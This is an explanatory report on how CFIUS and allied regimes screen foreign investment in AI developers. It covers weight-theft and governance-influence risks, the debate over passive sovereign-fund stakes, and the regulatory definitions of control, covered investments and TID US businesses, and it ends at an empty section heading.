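# Foreign Investment Screening of AI Developers: CFIUS, the UK Regime and Their Allied Counterparts

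## What foreign investment review is and why it reaches AI developers

Foreign investment review is the process by which a government decides whether a foreign purchase of shares or assets in a domestic company endangers national security. The government may clear the deal, attach conditions to it, block it, or unwind it afterwards by ordering the buyer to sell. In the United States, the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of government departments chaired by the Treasury, conducts these reviews. The United Kingdom reviews deals under its National Security and Investment Act 2021, and Canada, Japan, Australia and most members of the European Union have their own systems.

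For most of their history, these systems dealt with ports, defence suppliers and chip factories. They now also have to deal with AI developers, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI that train advanced general-purpose AI models. These companies raise tens of billions of dollars at a time, some of it from sovereign wealth funds, which are state-owned investment funds. The funds buy minority stakes, whereas the older law was designed for takeovers.

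### The committee and its history

President Gerald Ford set up CFIUS by executive order in 1975. *CFIUS at 50* (2026), by the law firm Kirkland & Ellis, describes the early committee as little more than an observer of foreign investment. In 1988, Congress passed the Exon-Florio amendment to the Defense Production Act, which gave the President the power to stop a deal, while the committee examined deals and advised. The main worry at the time was Japanese firms buying American defence companies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS)* (2026).

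The next change came after a company from the United Arab Emirates proposed to buy the commercial operations of six US ports. Amid the concern that followed, Congress passed the Foreign Investment and National Security Act of 2007, which gave the committee itself a statutory basis.

The most important change for AI developers is the Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act (FIRRMA), which President Trump signed on 13 August 2018. Members of Congress, the administration and some businesses feared for the country's technological lead as foreign firms, most of them Chinese, bought into US high-tech companies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *CFIUS Reform Under FIRRMA* (2020). Until then, a buyer generally had to be in a position to control a US business before CFIUS could act. Control means the power to decide important company matters, whether or not anyone uses it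 and whether it comes from votes, board seats or contracts. Rules that took effect on 13 February 2020, listed in CFIUS's *Laws and guidance*, extended review to certain non-controlling stakes that give a foreign investor particular kinds of access, rights or involvement in a "TID US business", meaning a company that deals in critical technologies, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data. A fund that bought three percent of such a company and sent an observer to its board meetings would probably have been outside CFIUS's reach in 2017 but could be within it today.

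The committee's nine members head the Departments of the Treasury, State, Defense, Justice, Commerce, Energy and Homeland Security, the Office of the US Trade Representative and the White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy. The Director of National Intelligence and the Secretary of Labor take part without a vote, and the Secretary of Agriculture joins for deals that involve farming. In its annual report for 2025, CFIUS commits itself both to addressing security risks and to keeping the United States the world's leading destination for foreign capital, two aims that can conflict. The America First Investment Policy, a presidential memorandum of February 2025, tries to reconcile them by directing the committee to make investment easier for allies and partners who keep a verifiable distance from foreign adversaries, and to restrict adversaries' investment in strategic sectors. The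 Treasury has since begun a pilot "fast track" for investors that give it detailed information about themselves before they have a deal to file.

### How a case runs

When a foreign investor agrees to buy a stake in a US company, the two sides can usually choose whether to notify CFIUS. They must file only in some cases, chiefly when a foreign government acquires a substantial interest in a TID US business or when the business makes export-controlled technology.

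The fund and the company can file a declaration, a short form with no fee. CFIUS then has 30 days to assess the deal, after which it may clear it, ask for a full notice, open a review on its own initiative, or tell the parties that it cannot reach a conclusion from the short form. In the last case, the parties can either file a notice or close the deal without protection.

A full notice starts a review of up to 45 days, led by the Treasury and a second department. The Director of National Intelligence analyzes the threat that the investor poses. The committee considers that threat together with the vulnerability of the US business, meaning what about it an investor could exploit, and the consequences for national security if the investor did so. If the committee needs more time, it opens an investigation of up to 45 further days, which it can extend by 15 days in "extraordinary circumstances".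 Deals that would give a foreign government control, or that involve critical infrastructure, also go to investigation unless the committee determines that they will not impair national security.

When the committee finds a risk, it can negotiate or impose a mitigation agreement, a set of binding conditions such as limits on the investor's access to technology. If it thinks no conditions would be enough, it can refer the case to the President, who has 15 days to decide and must announce the decision publicly. To stop a deal, the President must find credible evidence that the foreign investor might take action that threatens national security, and conclude that no other law deals adequately with the threat. Presidents have issued only eleven such orders. President Biden prohibited the Japanese company Nippon Steel from buying U.S. Steel, but President Trump reopened the case and allowed the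 purchase under a national security agreement that gives the US government some rights in the company.

The formal timeline allows at most 120 days from accepted notice to presidential decision. Many cases take longer because parties who run out of time withdraw and refile their notice, which restarts the clock. According to Kirkland & Ellis, this happened with about a quarter of the notices in 2025. Government shutdowns also stop the clock, and recent funding lapses froze deadlines in active cases for more than 120 days in total.

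A deal that is filed with CFIUS and cleared gains "safe harbor", which means that neither the committee nor the President will reopen it except on specific grounds, such as a material misstatement by the parties or a material breach of a mitigation agreement. A deal that nobody filed stays open to review indefinitely. The Chinese-owned company Suirui International bought Jupiter Systems, an American maker of audiovisual equipment, in 2020. President Trump ordered Suirui to sell Jupiter in 2025, and the Justice Department sued to enforce the order when Suirui failed to comply.

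With limited exceptions, the law requires CFIUS to keep confidential what the parties give it, including the fact that they have filed. This makes the committee's record on AI hard for outsiders to assess. If the public hears nothing about a foreign fund's stake in an AI developer, CFIUS may have cleared the stake without conditions, cleared it with conditions, or never looked at it.

### What a foreign state might want from an AI developer

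An AI developer's most valuable asset is a set of computer files containing the weights of its trained model, a very large collection of numbers that training adjusts repeatedly until the model produces useful output. Training takes an enormous amount of computing, but running the finished model takes far less. Anyone who has the files can run the model on their own hardware, retrain it for other purposes and remove its safeguards without the developer's consent. A thief who copies the weights leaves the original in place, so the developer may not notice the theft, and it has no way to recall the copy.

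Knowledge of how to train models keeps its value for longer than model weights, which go out of date as better models appear. It includes how a company selects and prepares its data, how it keeps a huge cluster of chips working together, and which promising ideas it tried and dropped. Much of this is known to staff or recorded in internal documents, and a competent visitor can learn some of it in conversation. A state that acquired it could build better models of its own.

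AI developers also hold sensitive user data. OpenAI (2026) reported in March that ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users, and people tell chatbots about their medical worries, legal problems and employers' business. An intelligence service would find such records useful.

A state might also want a say in what the company does. An AI developer decides which countries, armies and firms may use its models, where its data centers go and how much testing a model needs before release. It also decides what its models refuse to do and how they treat contested political subjects. Mark Skerry, a lawyer who advises clients on CFIUS matters, told the news service MLex (2026) that a slight adjustment to AI on social media platforms could change the way much of the US population understands an issue that bears on national security.

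CFIUS officials have described their concerns more broadly. Chris Pilkerton, the Treasury official who leads the committee's work, told a Washington conference in June 2026 that AI was "top of mind". According to MLex, he asked whether companies train models on personal data that someone could misuse, how a state might weaponize the technology, especially in combination with fields such as biotechnology or hypersonics, and what risks data centers bring. MLex's account does not mention the theft of weights, but it fits easily within the grounds on which the committee may act. These already include US technological leadership, cybersecurity and sensitive data, as a 2022 executive order spelled out. The Treasury has also set up an office of scientists and engineers who, according to Kirkland & Ellis, assess how readily a technology can be transferred and what a foreign buyer would learn from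 access to it.

Foreign investment in an AI developer can cause two kinds of harm. A foreign state may obtain the company's weights or know-how. The investor may also distort the company's governance by getting it to change its decisions about customers, safety or release, even if no weights or know-how leave the company.

The two harms need different remedies. Loss of technology is sudden and permanent. An order to sell, like the one against Suirui, makes the buyer give up its shares, but the buyer keeps whatever it learned in the five years before the order. A review therefore has to prevent this harm in advance by keeping the investor away from the technology. Distorted governance builds up slowly, and a government can partly reverse it, since a new board can drop a bad policy. However, it is much harder to detect. A stolen file may leave traces in a server log, but a decision made to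 please an investor looks from outside like any other business decision. One harm can also lead to the other, for instance if an investor pressed a company to release models faster and spend less on security.

Neither harm requires owning shares. Hackers can steal weights from a company they have no stake in, and a large customer or supplier can pressure management. Investment review is meant to address ownership, which is one of several routes to these harms.

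### Why the developers take the money

Developers have to reserve computing power years before they know what customers will pay for it. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion, in a round co-led by investors including MGX, an AI investment fund backed by the Abu Dhabi government. Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic raises $65B in Series H funding* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised $3.5 billion in March 2025 and $30 billion in February 2026, and that the Singaporean state fund GIC and the investment firm Coatue led the later round. In May Anthropic (2026) announced a further $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, with money from GIC, MGX and Temasek, Singapore's other state investor. A November filing, cited in EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026), puts the company's computing commitments at $900.9 billion,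 with $70.7 billion due within twelve months of the end of September 2026. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, puts its third-quarter revenue at $17.0 billion. A year at that rate would bring in $68 billion, slightly less than the obligations due in those twelve months. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, sees a threat to Anthropic's margins if demand slows, because the company is bound by its contracts while its customers can leave at any time.

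The company can still afford to turn down any particular investor. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that Anthropic had $131 billion left of the $141 billion it had raised. That money is mostly a reserve for future computing costs. How long the company can be selective depends on whether its revenue keeps pace with its commitments.

A company can also take investment without giving up control. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before it sold shares to the public, describes an unusual division of power. A trust whose trustees have no financial interest in the company generally elects the majority of the board. A company owned by the founders holds a single share with 50.1 percent of the votes on general matters. One class of stock, held mainly by strategic business partners, carries no votes except where the law requires them. Under these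 rules, a foreign fund could own a large part of Anthropic's economic value and still lose every contested vote. Anthropic's charter thus provides much of the separation between ownership and control that CFIUS sometimes requires through a proxy agreement. Under such an agreement, an investor keeps its shares while a person acceptable to the committee exercises the rights attached to them.

Investors can also influence a company without votes, though. They may receive technical briefings, rent data centers to the company, or be the most likely source of its next ten billion dollars. An executive deciding whether to refuse a request from such an investor's government would know, even without a board resolution, that refusing may cost the company money. The central question is whether a review of ownership can protect weights and governance when the investor has no formal control to take away.

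## Three views of what ownership review can achieve

People who agree that a foreign state might want an AI developer's weights, or a say in its decisions, disagree about how much a review of shareholdings can do to prevent either. The Trump administration holds that officials should look at the rights an investor receives and welcome investment that comes with no such rights. Several Democratic members of Congress reply that a large enough investor has influence regardless of the rights its shares carry. Specialists in AI security worry mainly about hackers, insiders and badly protected computers, and their work supports a case for regulating security directly.

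In July 2025 the press published parts of an internal message in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told staff that the company would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. He defended the plan but also gave the case against it, explaining how such investors could gain leverage over the company without casting a vote.

### Reviewing rights, not money

The White House's *America First Investment Policy*, issued on 21 February 2025, treats allied capital as an advantage in the competition over AI. President Trump wrote that an open investment environment would help ensure that AI is "built, created, and grown right here in the United States", and that money from allies, some of whom have "tremendous sovereign wealth funds", serves the national interest.

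Under the policy, officials consider an investor's distance from foreign adversaries and the rights and access that come with its investment. The listed adversaries are China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Nicolás Maduro's Venezuela. The more distance an investor keeps from them, the fewer restrictions it faces on access to sensitive businesses. The policy also welcomes passive investments from "all foreign persons". It defines these as non-controlling stakes that carry no voting, board or other governance rights, no managerial influence, no part in substantive decisions, and no access to non-public technology or technical information.

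This standard is demanding, but it does not depend on the size of the investment. A fund that invests ten billion dollars and receives only financial statements would meet it, while one that invests ten million and gets a private briefing on an unreleased model would fail.

On this view, shareholders influence a company through their rights. A fund with a purely economic claim on a developer can only hold or sell its shares, and cannot appoint a director, veto the release of a model or demand to see the training code. A long review of such a stake would delay the company's funding and occupy officials who could be examining a more dangerous buyer.

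The policy instructs government departments but does not change the statute that governs CFIUS or give investors any rights they could enforce in court. Parts of it would tighten review. Trump told officials to seek stronger powers over "greenfield" investments, in which a foreign company builds a new operation instead of buying an existing one, and to restrict adversaries' access to American talent and operations in sensitive technologies, especially AI. It is unclear how officials should treat a Chinese investor who buys non-voting shares, since Trump welcomes passive investment from everyone but also promises to use every legal instrument to keep investors with Chinese ties out of American technology.

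The fast track that the Treasury is piloting, officially called the Known Investor Program, also comes from this policy. CFIUS began the pilot in May 2025 with a sample of the foreign investors who file most often. They voluntarily and confidentially answer more extensive questions than an ordinary filing requires. In February 2026 the Treasury asked for public comments on the program's design. According to Mondaq's *Treasury Department Provides Additional Information, Requests Feedback on CFIUS Known Investor Program*, it proposed 15 criteria for admission, which mostly concern the investor's foreign status, its recent dealings with CFIUS and its ties to adversary countries. The law firm Gibson Dunn (2026) describes the program as primarily a way to speed up reviews for frequent filers, whose deals the committee often considers minimal risk.

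The full program has yet to start, but a US official expected it in 2027, according to Fitzgerald's *US expects to introduce fast-track foreign investment next year, official says* (2 September 2026). The program will not change which deals CFIUS can review or the steps the law requires. Dechert's *2026 FDI and National Security Review* (2026) advises investors not to assume that taking part guarantees clearance. A fund with no rights may have nothing to file, so the program should mainly help allied investors who want a board seat or some technical access.

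Amodei made a developer's case for allied money. Kurko (2025), in *Anthropic Opens Door to Gulf Investment*, quotes his estimate that the Middle East had "easily $100B or more" in capital and his warning that "without it, it is substantially harder to stay on the frontier". Anthropic had turned down Saudi money in 2024 on national security grounds, but by 2025 Amodei thought its rivals' deals in the region had put it at a significant disadvantage. *Anthropic's CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding*, in The Decoder, quotes him as writing that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was "a pretty difficult principle to run a business on". His safeguard, which resembled the White House's, was to keep the investments "narrowly scoped" and "purely financial" so that investors would gain no leverage.

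Whether stricter screening would send the money elsewhere depends on what the money is for. Gulf states have other places to build data centers. In early 2025, the UAE and France announced plans for an AI campus costing €30 billion to €50 billion. Shares in a leading developer are harder to replace, since most of the companies with the strongest models are American. If Washington kept a fund out of all of them, it would have few comparable companies to invest in, but if only one company turned it away, it could invest in that company's rivals. Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026) reports that the Emirati fund MGX already holds stakes in Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. Fear of losing the money is therefore a better reason for one company to accept it than for the government to relax its review, although less capital for the whole American industry could still slow it relative to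 China's.

The bluntest legal statement of this position comes from outside AI, in Paramount's bid for Warner Bros. Discovery, which was backed by $24 billion from the state funds of Saudi Arabia, Abu Dhabi and Qatar. In a letter to the Treasury released by Senator Warren's office (2026), members of Congress quote Paramount's claim to have "eliminated any potential CFIUS jurisdiction" because the funds had given up all governance rights and would hold non-voting shares. If Paramount is right, an AI developer could take any amount of foreign state money without a review, as long as the investor receives no governance rights.

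### Leverage without votes

Amodei doubted that Anthropic could take investors' money without giving them influence. According to Kurko, he wrote that "the implicit promise of investing in future rounds" could give investors "some soft power" and make their wishes harder to resist. He also worried that Anthropic might have to agree to other things to get the largest sums.

The leverage of an investor without votes can depend on how easily the company could replace it. Suppose a developer expects a state fund with no voting rights to put $5 billion into its next round, and the fund's government asks for a favor, such as a data center on its territory. The executives think refusing would raise the chance of the fund staying away by ten percentage points. If other investors would buy the same shares for 2 percent less, losing the fund would cost the company $100 million, so the expected cost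 of refusing is $10 million, which a company worth hundreds of billions can ignore. If nobody else would buy the shares, refusing adds a one-in-ten chance of a $5 billion shortfall just as the computing bills fall due.

The fund's government may never need to ask a company to change its plans. Executives who expect to need the fund's money may drop a plan that would annoy the fund before anyone there hears of it. They have less reason to do so when many investors are competing to buy in, or when the company can sell shares on the stock market. The pressure is greater in a downturn, when a state fund that invests for the long term might be one of the few buyers left.

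Members of Congress have developed the argument mostly over the Paramount deal. In a letter that Senator Booker's office (2026) released in April, Senators Cory Booker and Elizabeth Warren told the Treasury that "passive" describes an investor's formal rights but not its "informal leverage, relationship capital, or financial dependencies". They wanted CFIUS to ask whether the Gulf funds could put indirect pressure on editorial, political and strategic decisions at a company that would own CNN and CBS News. They thought the funds were likely candidates for the Known Investor Program and opposed using it to speed up the review of this deal.

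The argument fits an AI developer better than it fits Paramount, because a developer raises money repeatedly while a merger is financed once. Amodei's worry was about the later rounds. The senators' evidence of dependence is also mixed. They note that Larry Ellison, the father of Paramount's chief executive, personally guaranteed about $40.4 billion of the equity. That guarantee should make the company less dependent on the Gulf funds.

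Booker and Warren base their legal argument on a clause that covers arrangements designed to evade CFIUS. In the June letter from Senator Warren's office, she and three colleagues add that in 2018 Congress extended the committee's reach beyond controlling stakes. However, the extension covers only stakes that bring certain access or rights, so it is difficult to apply to a fund that has given up all of these. When Warren raised the Gulf money with the Treasury in December 2025, Champion (2026), an official there, replied only in general terms that CFIUS considers the security effects of any deal within its jurisdiction that officials identify.

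In an earlier letter to the Treasury, Blumenthal and Warren (2025) described the Saudi state fund's purchases in sport, video games and culture as a bid for influence. They warned that buying the games company Electronic Arts might give the fund access to AI research and user data. The fund was reportedly going to own a majority of Electronic Arts, so that deal involves ordinary control. We may learn something from it about a state investor's motives, but it is not evidence that the investor could achieve the same without voting rights.

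Elly Rostoum, writing for CEPA, a think tank in Washington, applies the worry to defense. She counts $5.3 trillion that foreign governments have pledged to invest in America since 2025, though she accepts that some of it may never arrive. The US military now uses frontier models for intelligence analysis, logistics and targeting, and Rostoum worries that the investors around the world on whom developers depend could come to influence how those companies govern themselves. Her main example is Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, which blacklisted the company after it refused to remove limits on the use of its models for mass surveillance and autonomous systems. The dispute shows how much can depend on a developer's internal decisions, but it is not an example of an investor shaping them. A company that was willing to defy the Pentagon may also be able to resist pressure from an investment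 fund.

Biddle (2026), in *Anthropic Says We Must Stop Authoritarian AI*, an article for The Intercept, raises a different objection to the same money. In May 2026 Anthropic published a policy paper arguing that democracies must stay ahead of authoritarian governments in AI. Biddle accuses the company of a double standard because the paper does not mention Abu Dhabi, an authoritarian monarchy that owns part of Anthropic. Someone worried about leverage could also suspect that Anthropic was avoiding criticism of its investor. The omission alone cannot show whether that is right, because the paper's focus on China is reason enough for it not to discuss the UAE.

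Investors may also gain leverage over the government that reviews them. *American National Security for Sale*, by the Democratic staff of the Senate Banking Committee, describes a deal made four days before Trump's inauguration in 2025. Investors linked to Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser and the chairman of MGX, put half a billion dollars into the Trump family's cryptocurrency company for a 49 percent stake. The report then lists ten decisions that benefited the UAE, including the Known Investor pilot, which Emirati officials had reportedly lobbied for. The report is partisan, and the order of events does not prove an exchange; the staff themselves write of a possible "pay to play" scheme. Still, the White House's approach depends on officials judging which investors deserve trust, and it works less well if those investors have business with the President's family.

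### Regulating security directly

Buying shares is a slow and conspicuous way to get hold of model weights. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav, Karpur et al., 2024), a RAND report, lists 38 ways to attack a developer and take its weights. They include stealing an employee's password, exploiting a software flaw, tampering with equipment before it arrives, and bribing or threatening staff. The report proposes five levels of security for developers, the highest of which should withstand most operations by the most capable states. It is about security, not investment law, but its findings support the argument that a government worried about theft should start with the developer's own defenses.

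A developer that serves customers from a foreign data center also generally keeps a copy of its model weights there, within reach of local staff and authorities. Senate Banking Democrats describe a preliminary agreement from May 2025 under which the UAE could import 500,000 advanced chips a year, along with plans for a five-gigawatt data center that would be among the largest in the world. An American developer could run its models at such a site without selling the UAE any shares.

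Technology can also leak through trade. The same staff report cites press accounts that American intelligence officials caught G42, an Emirati AI company, providing US technology that helped improve China's missiles. An enforced rule on what G42 may do with American technology would address that problem, whereas a rule on which shares it may buy would not.

A government that took this approach would set minimum security standards for developers, limit where they may store weights, and require a license before anyone sent weights or sensitive know-how abroad. The same rules would apply to all developers, whether or not they had foreign shareholders. CFIUS law already allows for this approach, since the President may block a deal only if no other law adequately addresses the threat. Better direct controls on technology should therefore reduce how often the President needs to block an investment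 to protect it.

Direct controls also have drawbacks. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two of its models for foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees in the United States. According to the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) from Senator Schiff's office, the department used a rarely invoked authority and cited an undisclosed security concern. The letter raises serious concerns about the process, the lack of transparency and the strategic effect. A badly designed access rule can cut off customers and researchers who have nothing to do with the threat, whereas a review of one share purchase affects one investor and one company.

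### How the three positions answer one another

Defenders of passive capital can agree with Amodei that a fund gets leverage from money it has not yet invested, but deny that reviewing its current shares would remove that leverage. If CFIUS made the fund sell its stake, the company would still want the next ten billion dollars, and a fund that had never owned a share would have the same leverage. The best protection may be more investors competing to put money in, and a fast track for trusted investors would help attract them. Defenders can also tell those who would regulate security instead that the two approaches are compatible, because a stake that brings technical access does not count as passive under the policy.

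The critics who worry about leverage have good support in the White House's own definition, which excludes shares that confer "any managerial influence". If officials take those words seriously, they have to consider how much a company depends on its investor as well as what the contract says. The defenders can respond that "confer" covers only influence that comes with the shares themselves, not influence through a future funding round. But that narrow reading would exclude the kind of influence that worried Amodei. Against the security specialists, the critics can argue that security measures do not prevent transfers that a company's own executives authorize. If a developer builds a data center abroad to please an investor's government, its security team will help to carry out the transfer. Security rules also cannot stop a company from softening its policy on who may use its models.

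Those who favor direct regulation can reply that officials do not need to detect pressure if the law forbids the concession. If the law bars developers from copying weights to any site below a certain standard of security, an executive whose investor wants a copy in its own country can refuse without offending anyone, because the company has no choice. Amodei's message, which Kurko quotes, gives this some support. He describes a "race to the bottom" in which companies gain an advantage by getting closer to Middle Eastern governments, and complains that without a common position Anthropic had to deal with the problem alone. A rule that bound every developer would remove that disadvantage. However, this approach works only for concessions that lawmakers can describe in advance. They can write a rule about where weights may go, but it is hard to imagine one that covers every decision about customers,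 testing or political content that a foreign state might want to influence. Supporters of direct regulation can also tell defenders of passive capital that sorting investors into allies and adversaries does little to protect a poorly guarded server, because a thief may come from any country and need not own shares.

### The facts that divide them

Part of the dispute is about values, such as how much risk a country should accept in return for faster growth. The rest is about facts, and the most basic question is whether current law lets CFIUS examine a stake that gives the investor no rights. The senators who oppose Paramount insist that it does, which the company denies. If Paramount is right, the critics are in effect asking Congress for a new law, and the Treasury cannot satisfy them however diligently it applies the current one.

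If another country's government can call in a deal because an investor might gain influence, without having to identify a specific contractual right, its record would show whether officials can judge informal influence fairly. That record would also help test the fear that strict screening drives investors away.

It also matters whether reviews, or the prospect of them, have changed what investors do. Tencent, a Chinese company that the Defense Department lists as having military ties, withdrew a $1 billion commitment to Paramount's bid after Warner's board raised the possibility of a long CFIUS review. Senator Booker's office cites a later press report that Tencent planned to return as a passive investor with several hundred million dollars. A defender of the rights test would say the law worked, because the prospect of review led a risky investor to reduce its stake. Booker and Warren see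 the same events as possible evidence of evasion.

If the Gulf funds that invested in AI developers received only a financial return, the White House's distinction describes the deals accurately, and the critics must show that influence followed anyway. If the funds also received briefings, board rights or promises about data centers, the investments were never passive in the policy's sense, whatever the companies called them.

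All of this assumes that officials know who the investor is. In the America First policy, the White House accuses China of investing through partner companies and funds in third countries. In February 2026, the week that SpaceX announced it would acquire xAI, two senators asked the Defense Department about reports of undisclosed Chinese money in SpaceX. There was no public information about how much of the company Chinese investors owned, according to *Warren, Kim Warn That Undisclosed Investments in SpaceX by Chinese Interests* (2026), from Senator Warren's office. Officials cannot test the trustworthiness of an investor they cannot identify, and a test of rights is useless if a hidden investor gets information through a friendly intermediary.

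The last factual question is whether conditions on an investor work. If a mitigation agreement reliably keeps a fund away from a developer's technology, the government can accept the money with less fear. The White House generally prefers conditions that a company can complete by a set date, such as closing an investor's account on a company server. But a ban on sharing model weights has to last as long as the investor holds its shares, and someone has to keep checking that both sides obey it.

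## Which stakes in an AI developer CFIUS can examine

Paramount's argument that CFIUS cannot review investors without governance rights is mostly right under part 800 of title 31 of the Code of Federal Regulations, the Treasury's rules on foreign investment. A stake that brings neither control nor certain kinds of access, rights or involvement is generally outside the committee's jurisdiction, however much it costs. However, the rules also cover some arrangements less formal than governance rights.

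### Control

eCFR's *Control*, part of the government's online edition of its regulations, defines control as the power, direct or indirect, to "determine, direct, or decide important matters affecting an entity". No fixed percentage amounts to control. The power may come from board seats, contracts, a "dominant minority" of the votes, a special share, an informal arrangement to act with other investors, or "other means".

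The definition lists ten kinds of important matters, including selling the company's main assets, moving research facilities, approving the budget, issuing shares, signing or ending major contracts, and appointing senior managers. It also lists the company's policy on confidential technical information and the hiring and firing of staff with access to sensitive technology. An investor that could decide which employees see a developer's model weights would therefore have a kind of power the definition covers.

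Whether a foreign investor controls a company depends on its rights as well as the size of its holding. In the regulation's examples, an investor has control if it holds 7 percent of the voting shares and can terminate significant contracts, or if it holds 9 percent and can veto important decisions such as the dismissal of senior executives. An investor with 13 percent and one of seven board seats does not have control, and neither does one with 20 percent that has signed an irrevocable agreement to stay passive.

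CFIUS can review a foreign company's purchase of voting shares even if the company temporarily agrees not to vote them. *Transactions that are covered control transactions*, CustomsMobile's reprint of the rules on which deals qualify, gives the example of a foreign company that buys half the voting shares of a US business and agrees not to use its votes for ten years.

CFIUS also considers whether foreign investors act together. Five unrelated foreign investors who hold half of a company's votes between them would control it if they voted as a bloc, but not if each acted alone. One factor is whether several investors belong to the same state, as GIC and Temasek do, so CFIUS could ask whether those two act together at Anthropic.

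Six common protections for minority shareholders do not in themselves give an investor control:

- blocking a sale of substantially all the company's assets, or a voluntary bankruptcy
- blocking contracts between the company and its majority investors
- blocking company guarantees of the majority investors' debts
- buying enough new shares to keep the same percentage of the company
- blocking changes to the rights of the investor's own class of shares
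- blocking changes to the company's charter that would remove any of these protections

CFIUS considers other protections case by case. The right to buy new shares matters most at AI developers because they raise money often. If a fund with 3 percent has this right and the developer raises $60 billion, the fund can invest another $1.8 billion without moving closer to control in the legal sense. It may still gain the "soft power" that worried Amodei, since the company will want it to use the right.

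A company's dependence on an investor's future money could count as control through "other means", but only if it gave the investor enough power to determine important decisions. The influence that Amodei described was weaker than that, and none of the examples in the definition treats financial dependence alone as control. CFIUS would have a better case against a fund that had become a developer's only realistic source of cash and was approving its budgets in practice.

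### Rights that bring in smaller stakes

A non-controlling stake of any size in a TID US business is a "covered investment", which CFIUS can review, if it gives the investor at least one of three things.

A small stake can fall under CFIUS review if it gives the foreign investor a place on the board, as a member or an observer, or the right to nominate someone. In one of the regulation's examples, a foreign company buys 4 percent of a business that makes a critical technology and gains the right to send an observer to board meetings. CFIUS can review that purchase without showing that the observer would hear anything sensitive.

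Another is access to "material nonpublic technical information". CustomsMobile's *Title 31*, which reprints the definitions, defines this as nonpublic information that someone would need to develop or produce a critical technology, or nonpublic knowledge of how certain critical infrastructure is designed, located or run. Financial results do not count, and a company may tell an investor that it has completed a prototype if it leaves out the technical details. An AI developer could presumably tell investors that it had finished training a model, but explaining how it did so might count as giving them access if the model was a critical technology.

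The third is involvement in substantive decisions about sensitive personal data, critical technologies or the listed infrastructure. These can concern contracts, corporate strategy, research budgets, cybersecurity or partnerships. Involvement includes being consulted but excludes voting one's shares. An investor with a 4 percent stake has made a covered investment if the company must consult it before licensing a critical technology to others, even if the company can ignore the advice.

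This definition partly supports the critics of passive capital. Involvement means a "right or ability to participate, whether or not exercised", and includes giving advice to a decision-maker. If executives always called a fund's chairman before deciding where to store user data, CFIUS could argue that the fund had the ability to participate even though its contract did not mention one. The fund could reply that the investment itself must "afford" that ability, and that executives would have called such an important financier anyway. "Afford" raises much the same problem as "confer" in the America First policy.

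Even read broadly, "involvement" covers only decisions about those three subjects. An informal say in the model's political content or pre-release testing would not make an investor's stake a covered investment unless the model is a critical technology.

### Whether an AI developer is a TID US business

A company becomes a TID US business through its technology, its work on infrastructure, or the personal data it holds.

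To qualify through its technology, the company must design, develop, test or produce at least one critical technology. These are mostly items on US export-control lists, together with emerging technologies that the government controls under section 1758 of the Export Control Reform Act. Whether an AI model qualifies depends on its export classification. Using someone else's critical technology is generally not enough. In the regulation's example, a manufacturer that buys a controlled component, checks that it fits and builds it into an uncontrolled product does not become a TID US business. By the same reasoning, a developer that only bought and installed export-controlled chips would not qualify through them.

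The infrastructure route covers companies that perform specified functions for a fixed list of systems, such as internet exchange points, oil storage, gas pipelines and the control systems of public water supplies. Training a chatbot resembles none of these, but a developer whose AI agents took over the cyber defense of a listed oil facility might come within the rules, because a company that runs such a facility's cyber defenses qualifies. Merely selling the facility off-the-shelf security software is not enough. For takeovers, but not covered investments, CFIUS can apply a broader definition of critical infrastructure that includes anything whose loss would have a "debilitating impact on national security".

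The personal data route fits consumer AI companies best. The data must identify individuals and fall into one of ten categories. The company must also have held or collected such data on more than one million people in the preceding twelve months, or plan to do so as part of its main business. The one-million threshold does not apply to a company that tailors its products to US military, intelligence or homeland security agencies, or markets to their staff.

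One of the ten categories is private electronic communications, including chats, but most chatbot conversations do not belong in it. The communications must be "between or among users", and a primary purpose of the service must be to let users communicate with other people. Someone who types a question to a model is not writing to another user. If a developer also ran a messaging service, the messages sent on it could fall within the category.

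What people tell a chatbot is more likely to count under other categories, such as data about a person's physical, mental or psychological health, or financial data that could reveal hardship. A user who asks about the side effects of an antidepressant while logged in with an email address has probably given the company identifiable health data. OpenAI has over 900 million weekly users, so it would pass the threshold if one in 900 had done something similar. People counted under different categories can also be added together. In the regulation's example, a firm with financial data on 400,000 people and health data on another 700,000 exceeds one million.

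Deleting conversations quickly would not help much, because data collected during the previous year counts even if the company has since deleted it. Encryption helps only if the company cannot decrypt the data. The definition covers medical information even if the company never asked for it. Many medical questions may concern a relative or a fictional character, but at this scale a developer would have to exclude nearly all medical conversations from its count to stay below the threshold.

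No threshold applies to genetic test results. Read literally, the rules could make a small chatbot company a TID US business because one American customer uploaded an identifiable DNA report. CFIUS would probably not base a major case on that, but a company that analyzes such reports for its customers should expect to qualify.

A developer with a popular chatbot is therefore probably a TID US business, whatever the export status of its models. This is less certain for a developer that sells only to other companies, because it depends on what data its customers send. A developer that stored patient records for a large hospital group would hold sensitive data even with no direct relationship to the patients. A new laboratory with no product might hold no such data, but it could still qualify if it had a demonstrated plan to collect it. The regulation gives the example of a start-up that told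 investors it expected more than a million subscribers to its mapping service. A laboratory that only does research could have valuable model weights and still fall outside the personal data route.

What CFIUS can do about a developer's investors depends partly on why the developer qualifies as a TID US business. If it qualifies only because of its user data, CFIUS can examine an investment that gives a foreign investor a board observer seat. Access to the model does not make an investment reviewable in the same way, because "material nonpublic technical information" covers only critical technologies and listed infrastructure. If the model is not a critical technology, a foreign fund with a small non-voting stake could receive a detailed briefing on its training, or conceivably a copy of its weights, without making a covered investment.

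### Exceptions and unusual forms of investment

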